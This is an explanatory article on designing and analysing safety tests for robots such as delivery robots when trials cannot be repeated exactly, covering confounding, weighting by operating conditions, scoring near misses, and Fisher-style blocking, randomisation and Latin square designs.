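# Safety tests for robots when test conditions cannot be repeated

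## Why a physical test cannot be run twice

A robot safety test is a set of runs that engineers use to judge whether the machine will hurt people, how often, and whether new software raises or lowers that risk. The machines include driverless cars, delivery robots, walking robots and factory arms. They are called embodied agents, meaning machines that sense and act in the physical world under software control. The system is the hardware and software under test, and robotics papers call its learned controller a policy. A trial is one run of the system from a start state to an end state, such as one delivery or one grasp. The conditions of a trial are everything outside the system that can change the result, from the weather to the people nearby.

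Ordinary software testing relies heavily on replay, which means running a system again under conditions identical to those of an earlier trial. When a program fails, the programmer restores the input and the random seed (the number from which the program generates its random choices) and reproduces the failure. After fixing the program, the programmer runs it on the same input to check that the fix worked. The programmer can also test two versions of the program on exactly the same inputs.

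Robot tests can be replayed in simulation, but even there an exact repeat is not guaranteed. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), the robotics team at Toyota Research Institute used a simulator that repeats exactly for a given seed, but could not guarantee that the policies, which ran on graphics processors, would do the same. On its real arms, the team could match start states only "within human error". *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) states that nobody can reproduce the exact conditions of a physical run.

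Consider a delivery robot that drives on pavements. It is an invented example, and so are all the figures attached to it below. The robot currently runs software A, and its maker wants to release an update, B. The maker has chosen a safety event, that is, an outcome defined before testing that counts as harm or as a step towards it: the robot passes within 0.5 m of a pedestrian at more than 1 m/s. The distance has some support. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, had 32 volunteers walk towards a robot in a hallway, and found that reported comfort rose sharply with distance up to about half a metre and then levelled off. Comfort was also lower at 2.8 m/s than at 1.4 m/s. (Discomfort is not injury, so the event is a step towards harm at most.)

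At noon, a robot running software A is moving at 1.2 m/s when it passes 0.4 m from a man looking at his phone. The maker cannot repeat the test to find out whether software B would have done the same, because the man has gone, the sun has moved, and the battery is lower.

### What changes between two trials

Weather is the obvious reason an outdoor test cannot be repeated exactly. In *One year in a forest*, Boxan, Lauzon and colleagues (2026) took a half-tonne robot vehicle along the same six routes in a northern forest, nine to twelve times each, over a year in which the temperature varied by 60 °C. Snow changed the scenery and also raised and tilted the vehicle, so that its sensors viewed the same route from a different position. Driving in snow took more energy, while the cold reduced what the battery could supply. Boxan and colleagues distinguish disturbances, which are short events such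 as a collision, from stressors, which are lasting changes such as snow cover or a replaced sensor. Outdoors the two often compound each other, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of either.

Light is harder to reason about because its effect depends on the surface it falls on and the camera that receives it. In *Reliability-Guided RGB-D Sensor Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps*, Tsai (2026) sent an indoor robot on 10 m drives past polished floors, glass walls and glossy tiles in window light. The robot's depth camera projects an infrared pattern, which reflections distort, so false obstacles appear on its map. *Reliability-Guided Depth Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, reports that with a standard mapping method the robot reached its goal in every trial without glare, in 81.5% of trials in mild glare and in 28.6%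 in severe glare. Tsai counted 14 collisions in the 98 severe-glare trials.

A large change in light can also have almost no effect on a robot's performance. Cowling (2026), in *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance*, ran four policies on a small robot arm in normal room light and again in about one eleventh of that light. The policies succeeded in 20 of 40 trials in normal light and 19 of 40 in dim light. The front camera's image darkened by only 3%, most likely because automatic exposure compensated. A light meter in the room is therefore a poor record of the images the policy received.

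The robot itself also changes between trials, sometimes quickly. In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) loaded a four-legged robot with 5 kg and walked it at 1 m/s. Its motors overheated after 19 minutes under an ordinary learned controller, but under one trained to manage heat it walked for 174 minutes, until the battery was empty. A trial's result can therefore depend on what the robot was doing 20 minutes earlier. *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026) reports outdoor runs that could not be started at equal motor temperatures. *Lessons Learned from Real-World Experiments with DyRET* (2019) warns that joints weaken as their motors heat, so testing candidates in a fixed order can produce differences that the candidates did not cause.

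Slower changes are easier to miss. During the trials for *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), which compared seven policies on 12 tabletop tasks, a carton and some velcro wore down, which may have changed the difficulty of the tasks that used them. On one of the three test stations, the front camera was misaligned for six of the seven policies. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) identifies network delay as another source of variation, which would affect any delivery robot that depends on a remote server.

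For a pavement robot, the least repeatable condition is probably other people. Cheon and Shin (2026), in *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, walked beside commercial delivery robots in two districts of Seoul for a week each. In the crowded district, people walked fast, often on the phone, and rarely looked down, so the knee-high robot repeatedly came close to hitting them. In the quieter district, passers-by stopped to look at it. At lunchtime the robot kept halting and sounding its horn, while outside peak hours it moved smoothly. Cheon and Shin chose places where the robots had operated for more than a year and the novelty had worn off. Familiarity could therefore distort a comparison that tests A in spring and B in autumn on the same street, because the pedestrians who meet B have had months of practice with A.

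Indoors, a tester can at least put the objects back, but the results can still change. Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025) report in *RoboChallenge* that the measured success rate can swing between 0% and 100% with the same props, task and model. They traced part of the problem to the person resetting the objects. Testers who had built the model and wanted it to do well placed objects in seemingly random positions that drifted towards a "sweet spot" where the model tended to succeed. They now lay a reference photograph over the live camera picture and have the tester move the objects until the two match. This steadied the results, but daylight still changes and cameras shift slightly over the months.

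Finally, the controller may itself be random. Many current policies choose each movement by drawing fresh random numbers and refining them, step by step, into an action. *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (Patil, Biza and colleagues, 2026) showed that replacing these random numbers with one well-chosen constant set improved performance on 46 of 51 tasks, with no change to the trained policy. *Residual Modeling Closes the Regression and Generative Policy Gap in Robot Learning* (2026) reports an experiment that isolates the effect of this randomness in simulation, where start states can be restored. One such policy made eight attempts from each of 100 start states. It succeeded in about 76% of single attempts, yet it solved every start state at least once, so a single failure is weak evidence that the next attempt from the same state will fail. Fixing the seed on a physical robot would remove this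 source of variation, but it would not reproduce the earlier trial, because the camera images that feed the policy would still differ.

### Two results from folding shirts

Kress-Gazit and colleagues provided a now-standard example of how much this can matter. Two robot arms folded a T-shirt, controlled by one of two policies, also labelled A and B but unrelated to the delivery robot's software. The evaluators ran each policy five times from each of five start conditions. A succeeded in 72% of its runs and B in 80%.

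Those totals don't show where the failures occurred. Both policies succeeded every time from three of the five starts, so all seven of A's failures and all five of B's came from the other two. If the evaluators had run A only from two of the easy starts and B only from the two hard ones, A would have scored 100% and B 50%, even though A had the slightly lower overall success rate.

The other result is more disturbing. After someone reorganised the laboratory, the evaluators ran policy A again, twice from each of four earlier start conditions. It had succeeded in 13 of 20 previous runs from those starts, but now it failed in all eight. Bad luck can't plausibly explain this, because if the true success rate were still 65%, the probability of eight straight failures would be $0.35^8$, or about 1 in 4,400. Something in the room had changed, and the evaluators only noticed because they had kept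 the start conditions the same. If they had tested A before the reorganisation and a rival policy after it, they might well have concluded that the rival was worse.

### Noise, bias and confounding

The two shirt results involve different kinds of error, and more testing cures only one kind.

Noise is chance variation in results that tends to average out over many trials. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues note in *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) that tests of robot arms often stop at 10 to 60 trials, which leaves a lot of noise in the results. Cowling measured some by accident when an operator ran the same ten-trial series twice, ten minutes apart. Both series had seven successes, but their outcomes matched on only six of the ten object placements, about as many as would match between two unrelated series with those success rates.

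A confidence interval shows how much noise remains in an estimate. It is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. In Cowling's comparison of light levels, the estimated change in success was −2.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −23 to +19. These data are compatible with either a serious loss or a sizeable gain in dim light, so finding no detectable difference after 40 trials at each light level does not show that there is no difference.

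Bias is error that is consistently in one direction, so repeating a biased procedure a thousand times only produces a more precise wrong answer. The sweet spot is an example. Confounding is bias that occurs when the effect of the system gets mixed up with the effect of the conditions it happened to be tested in. Cowling's study also has this weakness, as Cowling acknowledges, because all the normal-light trials took place on one day and all the dim-light trials on the next.

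The delivery robot shows how confounding gets past a confidence interval. Suppose that A makes 400 deliveries in a dry week, 24 of them with a safety event, and that B makes 400 in the rainy week that follows, 12 of them with an event. (These figures are invented, and no delivery has more than one event.) The rates are 6% and 3%. A common approximate formula for the 95% interval of the difference between two rates $p_A$ and $p_B$, each from $n$ trials, is

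$$(p_B - p_A) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n} + \frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n}}$$

which here gives −3 points, with a range from −5.9 to −0.1. Zero lies just outside, and the maker might announce that B has halved the danger.

The rain kept people indoors, so the robot passed only 2,000 pedestrians in the wet week, compared with 4,000 in the dry one. Both versions therefore had 6 safety events per 1,000 pedestrians passed, and these numbers show no sign that the update had any effect. The formula did not reveal this problem because it accounts only for noise. It also underestimated the noise, because it treated 400 deliveries from one wet week as 400 separate pieces of evidence.

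### Three questions that need different tests

The right alternative depends on what the maker wants to know, and "is the robot safe?" combines at least three questions.

Whether B is safer than A is the easiest of these questions to answer without replay, because A and B only need to face nearly the same conditions, not reproducible ones. This can be done, for instance, by running them close together in time and place, a technique known as blocking. Yakefu and colleagues call a test stable if one model gets the same score each time, and fair if the order of the models holds up. They point out that a test can be fair without being stable, because every score may fall together on a bad day. *Mulligan* (2026) cites the drop from 13 of 20 to 0 of 8 as the reason for alternating the compared policies within one session.

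A fair comparison of A and B is not enough to estimate how often B will cause a safety event. If A and B take turns on a quiet street in mid-afternoon, the maker may learn correctly that B is better and still badly underestimate how often either will cause an event in the lunchtime crowd. Estimating that rate requires trials that match the target conditions, meaning the conditions in which the robot will work, in the proportions it will meet them. If the event is rare, it also requires a great many trials. The Toyota team openly sets aside the question of absolute rates and treats relative success rates as its main result, because absolute rates depend on how difficult the testers make the task.

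To find the conditions in which B fails, the maker should run far more trials in low sun, on wet paving or among schoolchildren than an ordinary week would supply. The glare experiment did this with its three levels of glare, and it clearly located the weakness. But because the experiment set how often each level occurred, its results don't measure how often the robot fails in use. Averaging the three levels gives a success rate of about 70%, which would be the robot's real rate only in a building where each level occurred on a third of its journeys.

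## Defining the conditions and the harms a conclusion is about

Every safety rate depends on a mix of conditions, as the glare average does, even if the tester never wrote the mix down. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of software that tells photographs of dogs from photographs of cats. It recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%, while another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Both calculated correctly, but neither figure is right for Germany, where there are about three dogs for every four cats and the software would score 90.7%. Either tester could have reached that figure by weighting the results for cats and dogs by their proportions in Germany.

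To use the claim that a robot has a safety event on 2% of its trips, a reader needs to know which conditions the claim covers, how common each condition is, and what the tester counted as an event.

### A boundary and a population

Engineers of driverless vehicles call the set of conditions they designed a vehicle to handle its operational design domain, or ODD. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) lists the usual contents of an ODD as road types, traffic, weather and light, and geographical limits. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) explains that OpenODD, a format from the standards body ASAM, sorts the conditions into scenery, environment and dynamic objects such as pedestrians. The delivery robot's ODD might be the pavements of two named districts, between 7 a.m. and 11 p.m., in any weather except snow.

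An engineer can use an ODD to check whether a robot may operate on a rainy evening, but not to find out whether rainy evenings make up 2% or 30% of its work. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from the German Aerospace Center that builds the ODD from recorded operating data, because the lists that experts write early in development are often incomplete. The method merges near-identical records and makes each distinct state an anchor point. A new state counts as inside the ODD if it is similar enough to the anchors. The method keeps the number of visits to each state as evidence of coverage, but that number does not affect the boundary, so a state visited once can shape the ODD as much as one visited ten thousand times. This is reasonable for deciding where a system may operate, but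 estimating a rate requires the visit counts.

Crop breeders instead want to know how a new variety will perform across a population of conditions, which they call the target population of environments. Werner (2022), in *Design and analysis of field trials*, defines this as all the farms and future seasons in which farmers will grow a breeding programme's varieties. Season matters as well as place because the same field can be wet one year and dry the next. Breeders can't plant on every farm or sample future seasons, so they look for test sites that represent the whole population. Werner explains that repeating a trial in one environment makes the estimate more precise only for that environment, whereas repeating it across environments makes it more precise for the whole population. Similarly, running a robot on another 500 trips down the same quiet street mostly improves the estimate for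 that street.

The maker needs both the ODD, which sets the limits, and the target conditions, which describe how the robot's work is spread within those limits. Wiesbrock's proposal, developed for driverless trains, combines the two by making a structured list of everything the ODD contains and assigning a probability to each combination.

### Building the mix from records

If the robot is already in service, the maker can largely build the mix of conditions by counting. The delivery log gives the time and route of every trip in the past year. The maker can add the hourly rainfall from the nearest weather station and the height of the sun, calculated from the date, time and place of each trip. The sun's height is only a rough guide to light on a street with tall buildings and lamps, so a light meter on the robot would be better. The camera's exposure setting is also worth logging, because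 the front camera's image changed little in Cowling's dim-light test. The robot's count of the pedestrians it passed can be used to measure crowding.

The maker should measure how common a condition is by counting trips, not hours. Rain might affect 10% of trips even if it falls in only 7% of opening hours, because people order more food when it rains. Conditions also tend to occur together. If 20% of trips are at night and 10% are in rain, the share on rainy nights is 2% only if rain and darkness are unrelated, which isn't the case in a city with wet winters.

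Counting trips directly accounts for links between factors, but only if there aren't too many combinations. Five factors with four levels each produce 1,024 combinations, many of which will have few or no trips in a year's log. Wiesbrock instead specifies how common each level is on its own, describes the main dependencies as functions (temperature depends on season, for example), and uses an algorithm to calculate the probabilities of the combinations.

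Wiesbrock recommends dividing the conditions until the failure rate is likely to be the same for every case within a category. "Rain" is too broad a category if the robot fails on 5% of trips in drizzle and 40% in a downpour, because a team that tested only in drizzle would report too low a failure rate for rain in general. Wiesbrock concedes that testers with realistic resources can hardly carry out the division systematically. But in Wiesbrock's experiments, even a rough model of how often conditions occur did significantly better than the common practice of covering combinations evenly.

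Logs cover only past service. If staff kept the robots indoors during storms, the log will contain almost no storm trips, so a maker who plans to let software B work through storms will have to estimate the share of trips in storms from the weather record.

### Weighting the results

Let $w_k$ be the share of trips in service that take place in condition $k$, with all the shares adding up to 1, and let $\hat r_k$ be the event rate measured in that condition. The estimated rate in service is

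$$\hat r=\sum_k w_k\,\hat r_k .$$

Suppose that the maker has run 1,000 test trips with software B, mostly on dry days because those were convenient. (The figures are again invented and have no connection with the earlier dry-week and wet-week example.)

| Condition | Test trips | Trips with an event | Event rate | Share of trips in service | Share × rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 900 | 9 | 1% | 70% | 0.7% |
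| Dry night | 80 | 4 | 5% | 20% | 1.0% |
| Rain | 20 | 4 | 20% | 10% | 2.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 17 | 1.7% | 100% | 3.7% |

Pooling all the trips gives 17 events in 1,000, or 1.7%. Weighting each condition by its share of service gives 3.7%. The rates differ because rain accounts for 2% of the test but 10% of service.

The weighted figure is the better estimate, but it is shaky. More than half of it comes from four events on 20 rainy trips, and the exact 95% confidence interval for 4 out of 20 runs from about 6% to 44%. Putting those two limits into the sum moves the total from 2.3% to 6.1%, even if the other two rates are treated as known. The variance of the estimate, which measures its noise, is approximately

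$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat r)\approx\sum_k w_k^2\,\frac{\hat r_k(1-\hat r_k)}{n_k},$$

where $n_k$ is the number of test trips in condition $k$. Here the 20 rainy trips account for about 73% of the variance. Another thousand trips on dry days would barely reduce it.

The maker could do much better with the same budget. For a fixed total, the variance is lowest when the number of trips in each condition is proportional to $w_k\sqrt{r_k(1-r_k)}$, a rule usually credited to the statistician Jerzy Neyman. In this example that means about 455 trips on dry days, 284 on dry nights and 261 in rain, which would cut the approximate margin of error from about 2 percentage points to just under 1. The rule needs rough event rates in advance, so the maker would have to run a small pilot first. (The 20 rainy trips would also count for less if they all took place on one wet afternoon.)

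The shares are uncertain as well. With these rates, each percentage point of work that moves from dry days to rain adds 0.19 points to the total. Publishing the rate for each condition alongside the total is therefore sensible, because an operator in a wetter city can then recalculate the total with its own shares. If the maker has recorded too many conditions to sort trips into groups, it can use regression for a similar purpose.

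### Conditions nobody listed

A condition that is missing from the list gets a weight of zero, however dangerous it is. The delivery robot might meet a street market, a burst water main or the crowd leaving a football match, and none of these appears in the table. Better planning can add some of the missing conditions, but not all of them. Wiesbrock says that nobody can list every driving situation, and *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025) notes that ODD definitions often rely on simplifications because there are so many possible conditions.

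OpenODD makes engineers choose how to treat conditions they did not specify. The restrictive mode places these conditions outside the ODD, and the permissive mode places them inside. The restrictive mode protects people only if the robot or a remote supervisor notices an unspecified condition and the robot stops in time. In the permissive mode, the robot keeps driving in conditions that may never have been tested.

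The maker can at least estimate what share of trips fall outside the listed conditions by having someone watch video from a random sample of trips in service. Suppose 1% do. The event rate on those trips could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the overall rate could be anywhere from about 3.7% to 4.7%. An uncertainty of one percentage point is tolerable for a near miss, but not for a serious injury that occurs once in 100,000 trips under the listed conditions, because the 1% of trips outside those conditions could account for almost all of the risk.

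### Choosing what to count

People care most about harm, such as an injury. A test of 1,000 deliveries will probably include no injuries, so testers also count more frequent events, though each has weaknesses as a measure of harm.

Contact with a person or object is fairly easy to recognise, but a brush against a coat and a blow to a child's shin each count as one contact unless the tester also records severity. Near misses are more common than contacts, and the delivery robot's safety event is a near miss. Near misses are useful for estimating injury risk only to the extent that they predict injuries, and separate evidence is needed to show that they do.

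Human interventions, in which a supervisor takes control or presses the stop button, are easy to log, but they depend on the supervisor as well as the robot. A nervous supervisor will intervene more often than a relaxed one, and a supervisor who knows that the new software is running may be quicker to press the button. Rule violations, such as crossing on a red light, can be counted even when nobody else is nearby, but a robot can obey every rule and still trip someone.

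The maker should count interventions and injuries separately, because they are different kinds of events and their sum is not a useful measure. The maker should also record whether the robot completed its delivery, because a robot could avoid both by refusing to leave the depot.

Observers can disagree about whether a robot has succeeded at even a simple task. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe a robot that was supposed to pour ice from a cup into a sink. It poured the ice, hesitated for a few seconds with the cup above the table, then put the cup down and tipped it over. Of the three researchers watching, two called the run a failure and one called it a success. A better criterion would have required the robot to pick up the cup, pour all the ice into the sink and return the cup to the table without tipping it over.

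They recommend that the designer of the behaviour write such criteria before the test and that someone else score the runs. A designer who scores the runs can fill gaps in the wording without noticing, whereas another person will have to ask. For the delivery robot, that person might ask whether the 0.5 m is measured from the robot's edge or its centre, and whether the event counts if a child runs up to touch the robot. Settling these questions in advance also prevents the maker from looking at the results and then choosing the distance that makes B look best.

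A scoring rubric extends this to several yes-or-no questions about each run. Kress-Gazit and colleagues used one to compare three policies for flipping and serving a pancake, which succeeded in 15 of 18 runs, 11 of 17 and 4 of 23. The rubric also recorded whether the robot had collided with anything. The second policy had collisions in two runs, while the other two had none, including the one that usually failed the task. Two collisions are too few to rank the policies on safety, but they would have been missed if only success rates had been recorded.

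### Scoring how close a run came to breaking a rule

A yes-or-no count treats a pedestrian missed by a centimetre the same as one missed by three metres. Signal temporal logic, a notation for rules about measurements over time, avoids this because a computer can use it to calculate both whether a run obeyed a rule and by what margin.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues applied it to a robot arm that pushed a bowl of imitation fruit across a table, preferably without touching the table itself. They used the height $z$ of the end of the arm and the reading of a contact sensor, which was around 20 with no contact and above 500 during contact. The rule was

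$$\Box\big((\text{contact}>100)\rightarrow(z>0.25)\big),$$

where the square means "at all times" and the arrow means "if, then". Whenever the arm is touching something, in other words, its end must be higher than 0.25.

The rule holds at a given moment if there is no contact or if the arm is high enough. The margin at that moment is the larger of $100-\text{contact}$ and $z-0.25$, and the score for the run is the smallest margin at any moment. An arm that never touches anything scores about $100-20=80$. During contact, $100-\text{contact}$ is far below zero, so the margin is $z-0.25$ and the score is close to 0. A negative score means the arm was too low during contact and broke the rule.

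The scores for six policies fell into these two groups, around 80 and around 0. One policy mostly scored about 80, but only because it usually failed to touch the bowl, so a high score does not necessarily indicate careful behaviour. Another policy had negative scores in most of its runs. The gap between 80 and 0 has no physical meaning, because one number is based on a contact sensor and the other on a height.

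The delivery robot's safety event can be scored in the same way. Let $d_t$ be the distance to the nearest pedestrian in metres at time $t$ and $v_t$ the robot's speed in metres per second. Dividing each margin by its own limit, 0.5 m or 1 m/s, puts distance and speed on a common scale:

$$\rho=\min_t\,\max\left(\frac{d_t-0.5}{0.5},\;\frac{1-v_t}{1}\right).$$

The robot that passed 0.4 m from the man with the phone at 1.2 m/s would score −0.2, assuming that this was the worst moment of its trip. At the same speed and a distance of 0.55 m it would have scored +0.1, which is not a safety event but is close to one. If B's scores cluster nearer to zero than A's, the maker has an early warning even when neither version has had an event. (The choice of scale affects the scores, so it belongs in the criteria written before the test.)

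Kress-Gazit and colleagues say the main difficulty is getting measurements, since the position of every object is available in a simulator but not on a physical robot. This can bias a comparison on a pavement if the distances come from the robot's own detection software. A pedestrian the software misses produces no distance and no safety event, so an update that detects fewer people could appear safer. The maker should measure distance the same way for A and B, preferably from video or sensors that the software under test does not process.

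### How laboratories test the safety of robot models

Laboratories that build general-purpose robot models often use a different kind of test. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report from Google DeepMind, treats safety as a series of layers, from reasoning about whether an action is dangerous to low-level systems that avoid collisions. For the reasoning layer, it uses the ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark, which draws on real injury reports. One report describes a three-year-old boy who had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to judge the danger and its severity.

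Other parts of the benchmark test whether a model respects the limits of a particular robot body, such as a maximum force, and whether it recognises a danger developing in a video. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced the benchmark and found gaps in the models' performance. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, reports that every leading model tested had a violation rate of at least 30% when it had to consider the robot's limits, physics and images together. The models tested, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, are now more than a year old.

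Google DeepMind's newer tests are closer to a robot's actual work. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes ASIMOV-Agentic. This test measures whether a model refuses unsafe tool calls (requests to run a function, such as a movement), predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is unsure. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model stopped a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear.

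*Inspect Robots* (2026) uses a narrower definition, measuring how often general-purpose language models controlling real robot arms refused four unsafe instructions, which involved a doll, a burner, a toaster and a brick. Four of the six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, refused in most trials to mutilate a human-shaped object.

These tests examine how a model responds to a dangerous situation or instruction. They do not measure how often such situations arise where the robot will work, so their scores cannot be converted into a rate of harm. A model could refuse every dangerous instruction and still injure someone by misjudging a distance. *ARC* similarly objects that ASIMOV-Agentic checks a model's behaviour under test conditions but does not establish what a specific robot may do at a specific site.

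Google DeepMind does not present its results as proof that a robot is safe to deploy. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the function that stops a robot when people enter its work area as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The company's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, such as transportation.

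## Comparing systems within the same passing conditions

Suppose software A causes a safety event on 2% of dry trips and 10% of wet trips, while software B causes one on 1% of dry trips and 6% of wet trips. (All figures for the delivery robot in this section are invented.) B is safer in both kinds of weather. The maker runs 500 trips with each version, but most of A's trips are in dry weather and most of B's are in wet weather.

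| Software | Dry trips | Events | Wet trips | Events | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 8 | 100 | 10 | 3.6% |
| B | 100 | 1 | 400 | 24 | 5.0% |

If the maker went by the overall rates, it would reject the safer software, and more trips in the same proportions would not correct the mistake. If B had made 400 dry trips and 100 wet ones, as A did, its rate would have been 2.0%.

The maker could correct this comparison by weighting, because the log shows which trips were wet. But weighting can't correct for conditions missing from the log, such as a school outing or a worn wheel. It is safer to plan the test so that A and B meet nearly the same conditions. Crop researchers worked out how to do this in the 1920s, for fields whose soil varies from one end to the other.

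### Fisher's three principles

In 1843 John Lawes and Henry Gilbert began comparing fertilisers on wheat at Rothamsted, an estate in Hertfordshire. They gave each fertiliser its own long strip of a field called Broadbalk. *Analysis of variance in soil research* (Webster and Lark, 2018) reports that when the statistician R. A. Fisher came to analyse the data in 1919, he couldn't tell whether a strip's high yield came from better fertiliser or better soil. In a meadow called Park Grass, the treatments had no repeat plots, so he couldn't tell how much the response to any one treatment varied.

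Fisher's remedy combined replication, randomisation and blocking. Replication means testing each treatment several times, which shows how much the results vary when the treatment stays the same. Randomisation means assigning treatments to plots at random. One treatment may still get better soil, but only by luck, and a statistician can calculate how much difference that luck is likely to make. Blocking means dividing the field into small areas of fairly even soil and growing every treatment in each area, so that each treatment is compared only with its neighbours.

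Unlike blocking, randomisation guards against bias even from conditions that nobody has thought of, but it leaves in noise that blocking would remove. Webster and Lark explain that a trend across the field doesn't bias a randomised experiment but does make real differences harder to detect.

Rothamsted Research's *Methods of Field Experimentation* (1926) describes how the staff wrote the possible arrangements of a block on cards, shuffled them and drew one. The older trials were liable to errors of at least 10% in any year, and nobody could say how large the error was in a given trial. The new method provided an estimate of the error, but it was costly because a single experiment could need 50 to 80 plots.

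### A randomised schedule for the delivery robot

For the robot, a block is a short period on one route. The maker might define it as two deliveries along the same street within 45 minutes, one with A and one with B, and toss a coin to decide which goes first. The first few blocks could look like this:

| Block | Time | Route | First trip | Second trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday, 08:00 | Past the school | B | A |
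| 2 | Monday, 13:00 | Market street | A | B |
| 3 | Tuesday, 18:00 | Station to flats | A | B |
| 4 | Thursday, 21:00 | Riverside | B | A |

The times and routes should come from the target conditions, and only the order within each block should be random. Ideally the same robot makes both trips, with a change of software in between, because two robots of the same model can differ in their brakes or cameras. If the maker has to use two robots, it should swap the software between them after each block.

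*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a statistics guide for engineers, warns against running all trials of the old system in the morning and all trials of the new one in the afternoon.

Rain will sometimes start between the two trips of a block. The maker should keep such blocks, because the coin decided which version ran in the rain, and over many blocks each version will do so about equally often. Discarding a block after seeing the result would let in the bias that the coin was meant to prevent. Some trials have to be repeated, but the maker should set the rule for repeating them before the test starts. In *Rho* (2026), a paper on adaptable robot models, the testers repeated a trial if an unrelated camera, communication or hardware fault stopped it before the policy had done anything meaningful. If the policy's own behaviour interrupted the trial, they scored it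 as a failure.

### How much blocking gains

Suppose that the maker scores each trip on a continuous scale, such as how close the robot came to breaking the distance rule. The scores in block $i$ are then

$$y_{Ai}=\mu_A+b_i+e_{Ai},\qquad y_{Bi}=\mu_B+b_i+e_{Bi},$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the true averages, $b_i$ is the effect of that block's conditions on both systems, and $e$ is whatever else varied from trip to trip. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance of the block effects and $\sigma_e^2$ the residual variance. If A makes $n$ trips and B makes $n$ trips, each in a different block picked at random, both sources of noise enter the difference between the two averages:

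$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar y_B-\bar y_A)=\frac{2(\sigma_b^2+\sigma_e^2)}{n}.$$

If A and B share $n$ blocks, $b_i$ cancels when the maker subtracts one score from the other, which leaves

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar y_B-\bar y_A)=\frac{2\sigma_e^2}{n}.$$

With a block variance of 4 and a residual variance of 1, the first formula gives $10/n$ and the second gives $2/n$, a fivefold reduction. Twenty trips per system in shared blocks would then be as informative as 100 trips per system in separate blocks.

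The gain in precision is much smaller for a rare yes-or-no event. With the event rates at the start of this section, and half the blocks dry and half wet, sharing blocks would reduce the variance of the difference by only about 2%, because nearly all the noise comes from whether an unlikely event occurs on a particular trip. Sharing blocks would still prevent the reversal in the first table, since A and B would make equal numbers of wet trips. To gain much precision as well, the maker needs a score that varies on every trip.

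Blocking also has the small drawback of reducing the degrees of freedom, which measure how much information the data provide for estimating the residual variance. Webster and Lark give the degrees of freedom as $k(n-1)$ for a fully randomised test of $k$ systems and $(k-1)(n-1)$ for a blocked one. For two systems and 20 blocks, blocking reduces the number from 38 to 19, which widens a 95% confidence interval by about 3% if the residual variance is the same. With only five blocks, the number falls from 8 to 4 and the interval widens by 20%, so blocking helps only if the blocks really differ. Webster and Lark add that an analyst who finds little difference between the blocks should still keep them in the analysis, because the calculation has to match how the treatments were randomised.

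### Latin squares and crossover orders

Light fades through the afternoon and a battery runs down over a series of trips, so a version that always goes second is tested under different conditions from one that always goes first. Cowling ran four policies in the same order on both days of the lighting experiment. On the first day, the light on the workspace was 477 lux for the first policy and 556 lux for the last, because the sun was rising. The cameras probably compensated for a change that small, but any other drift during the morning would have helped or hurt the same policies on both days.

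A Latin square balances two sources of variation at once. Suppose that the maker has two more candidates, C and D, and can run one version in each of four time slots on each of four days:

| Day | 09:00 | 12:00 | 15:00 | 18:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | C | A | D | B |
| Tuesday | B | D | A | C |
| Wednesday | A | C | B | D |
| Thursday | D | B | C | A |

In a Latin square, each of the four versions runs once on each day and once in each time slot. A wet Tuesday affects all four equally, and so does the low battery at 18:00 if the robot starts each day fully charged. There are 576 squares of this size, and the maker should draw one at random. In fertiliser trials, Rothamsted Research found Latin squares more accurate than randomised blocks but less widely applicable. The robot maker would face similar limits. The numbers of days and time slots must both equal the number of versions,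 and the balance is exact only if the effects of day and time add together. For example, a downpour at 18:00 on Tuesday would affect only version C. A single square also leaves only six degrees of freedom for estimating error, so the maker would need several squares.

With two versions, the square has only two orders, AB and BA, and the design is called a crossover. Let $\delta$ be the true difference, B minus A, and let $d$ be the change in score that comes from going second. The measured difference is $\delta+d$ in AB blocks and $\delta-d$ in BA blocks. With equal numbers of each, the drift cancels and the average is $\delta$. If every block ran in the order AB, the maker would measure $\delta+d$ no matter how many blocks it ran.

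The order ABBA does the same within a single session. A makes the first and fourth trips and B makes the second and third, so both have an average position of 2.5, and any steady drift affects them equally.

### Fisher against Student

William Gosset, a brewer at Guinness who published as "Student", thought randomisation was unnecessary in field trials because regular patterns already cancel drift. He favoured layouts such as AB BA AB BA and argued with Fisher about them for years.

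Fisher accepted that a regular layout could make the comparison more accurate, but objected that nobody would know how accurate it was. The usual analysis estimates the noise from how much plots with the same treatment differ. In a regular layout, that spread may not match the chance differences between treatments, which would make the confidence interval and the significance test unreliable.

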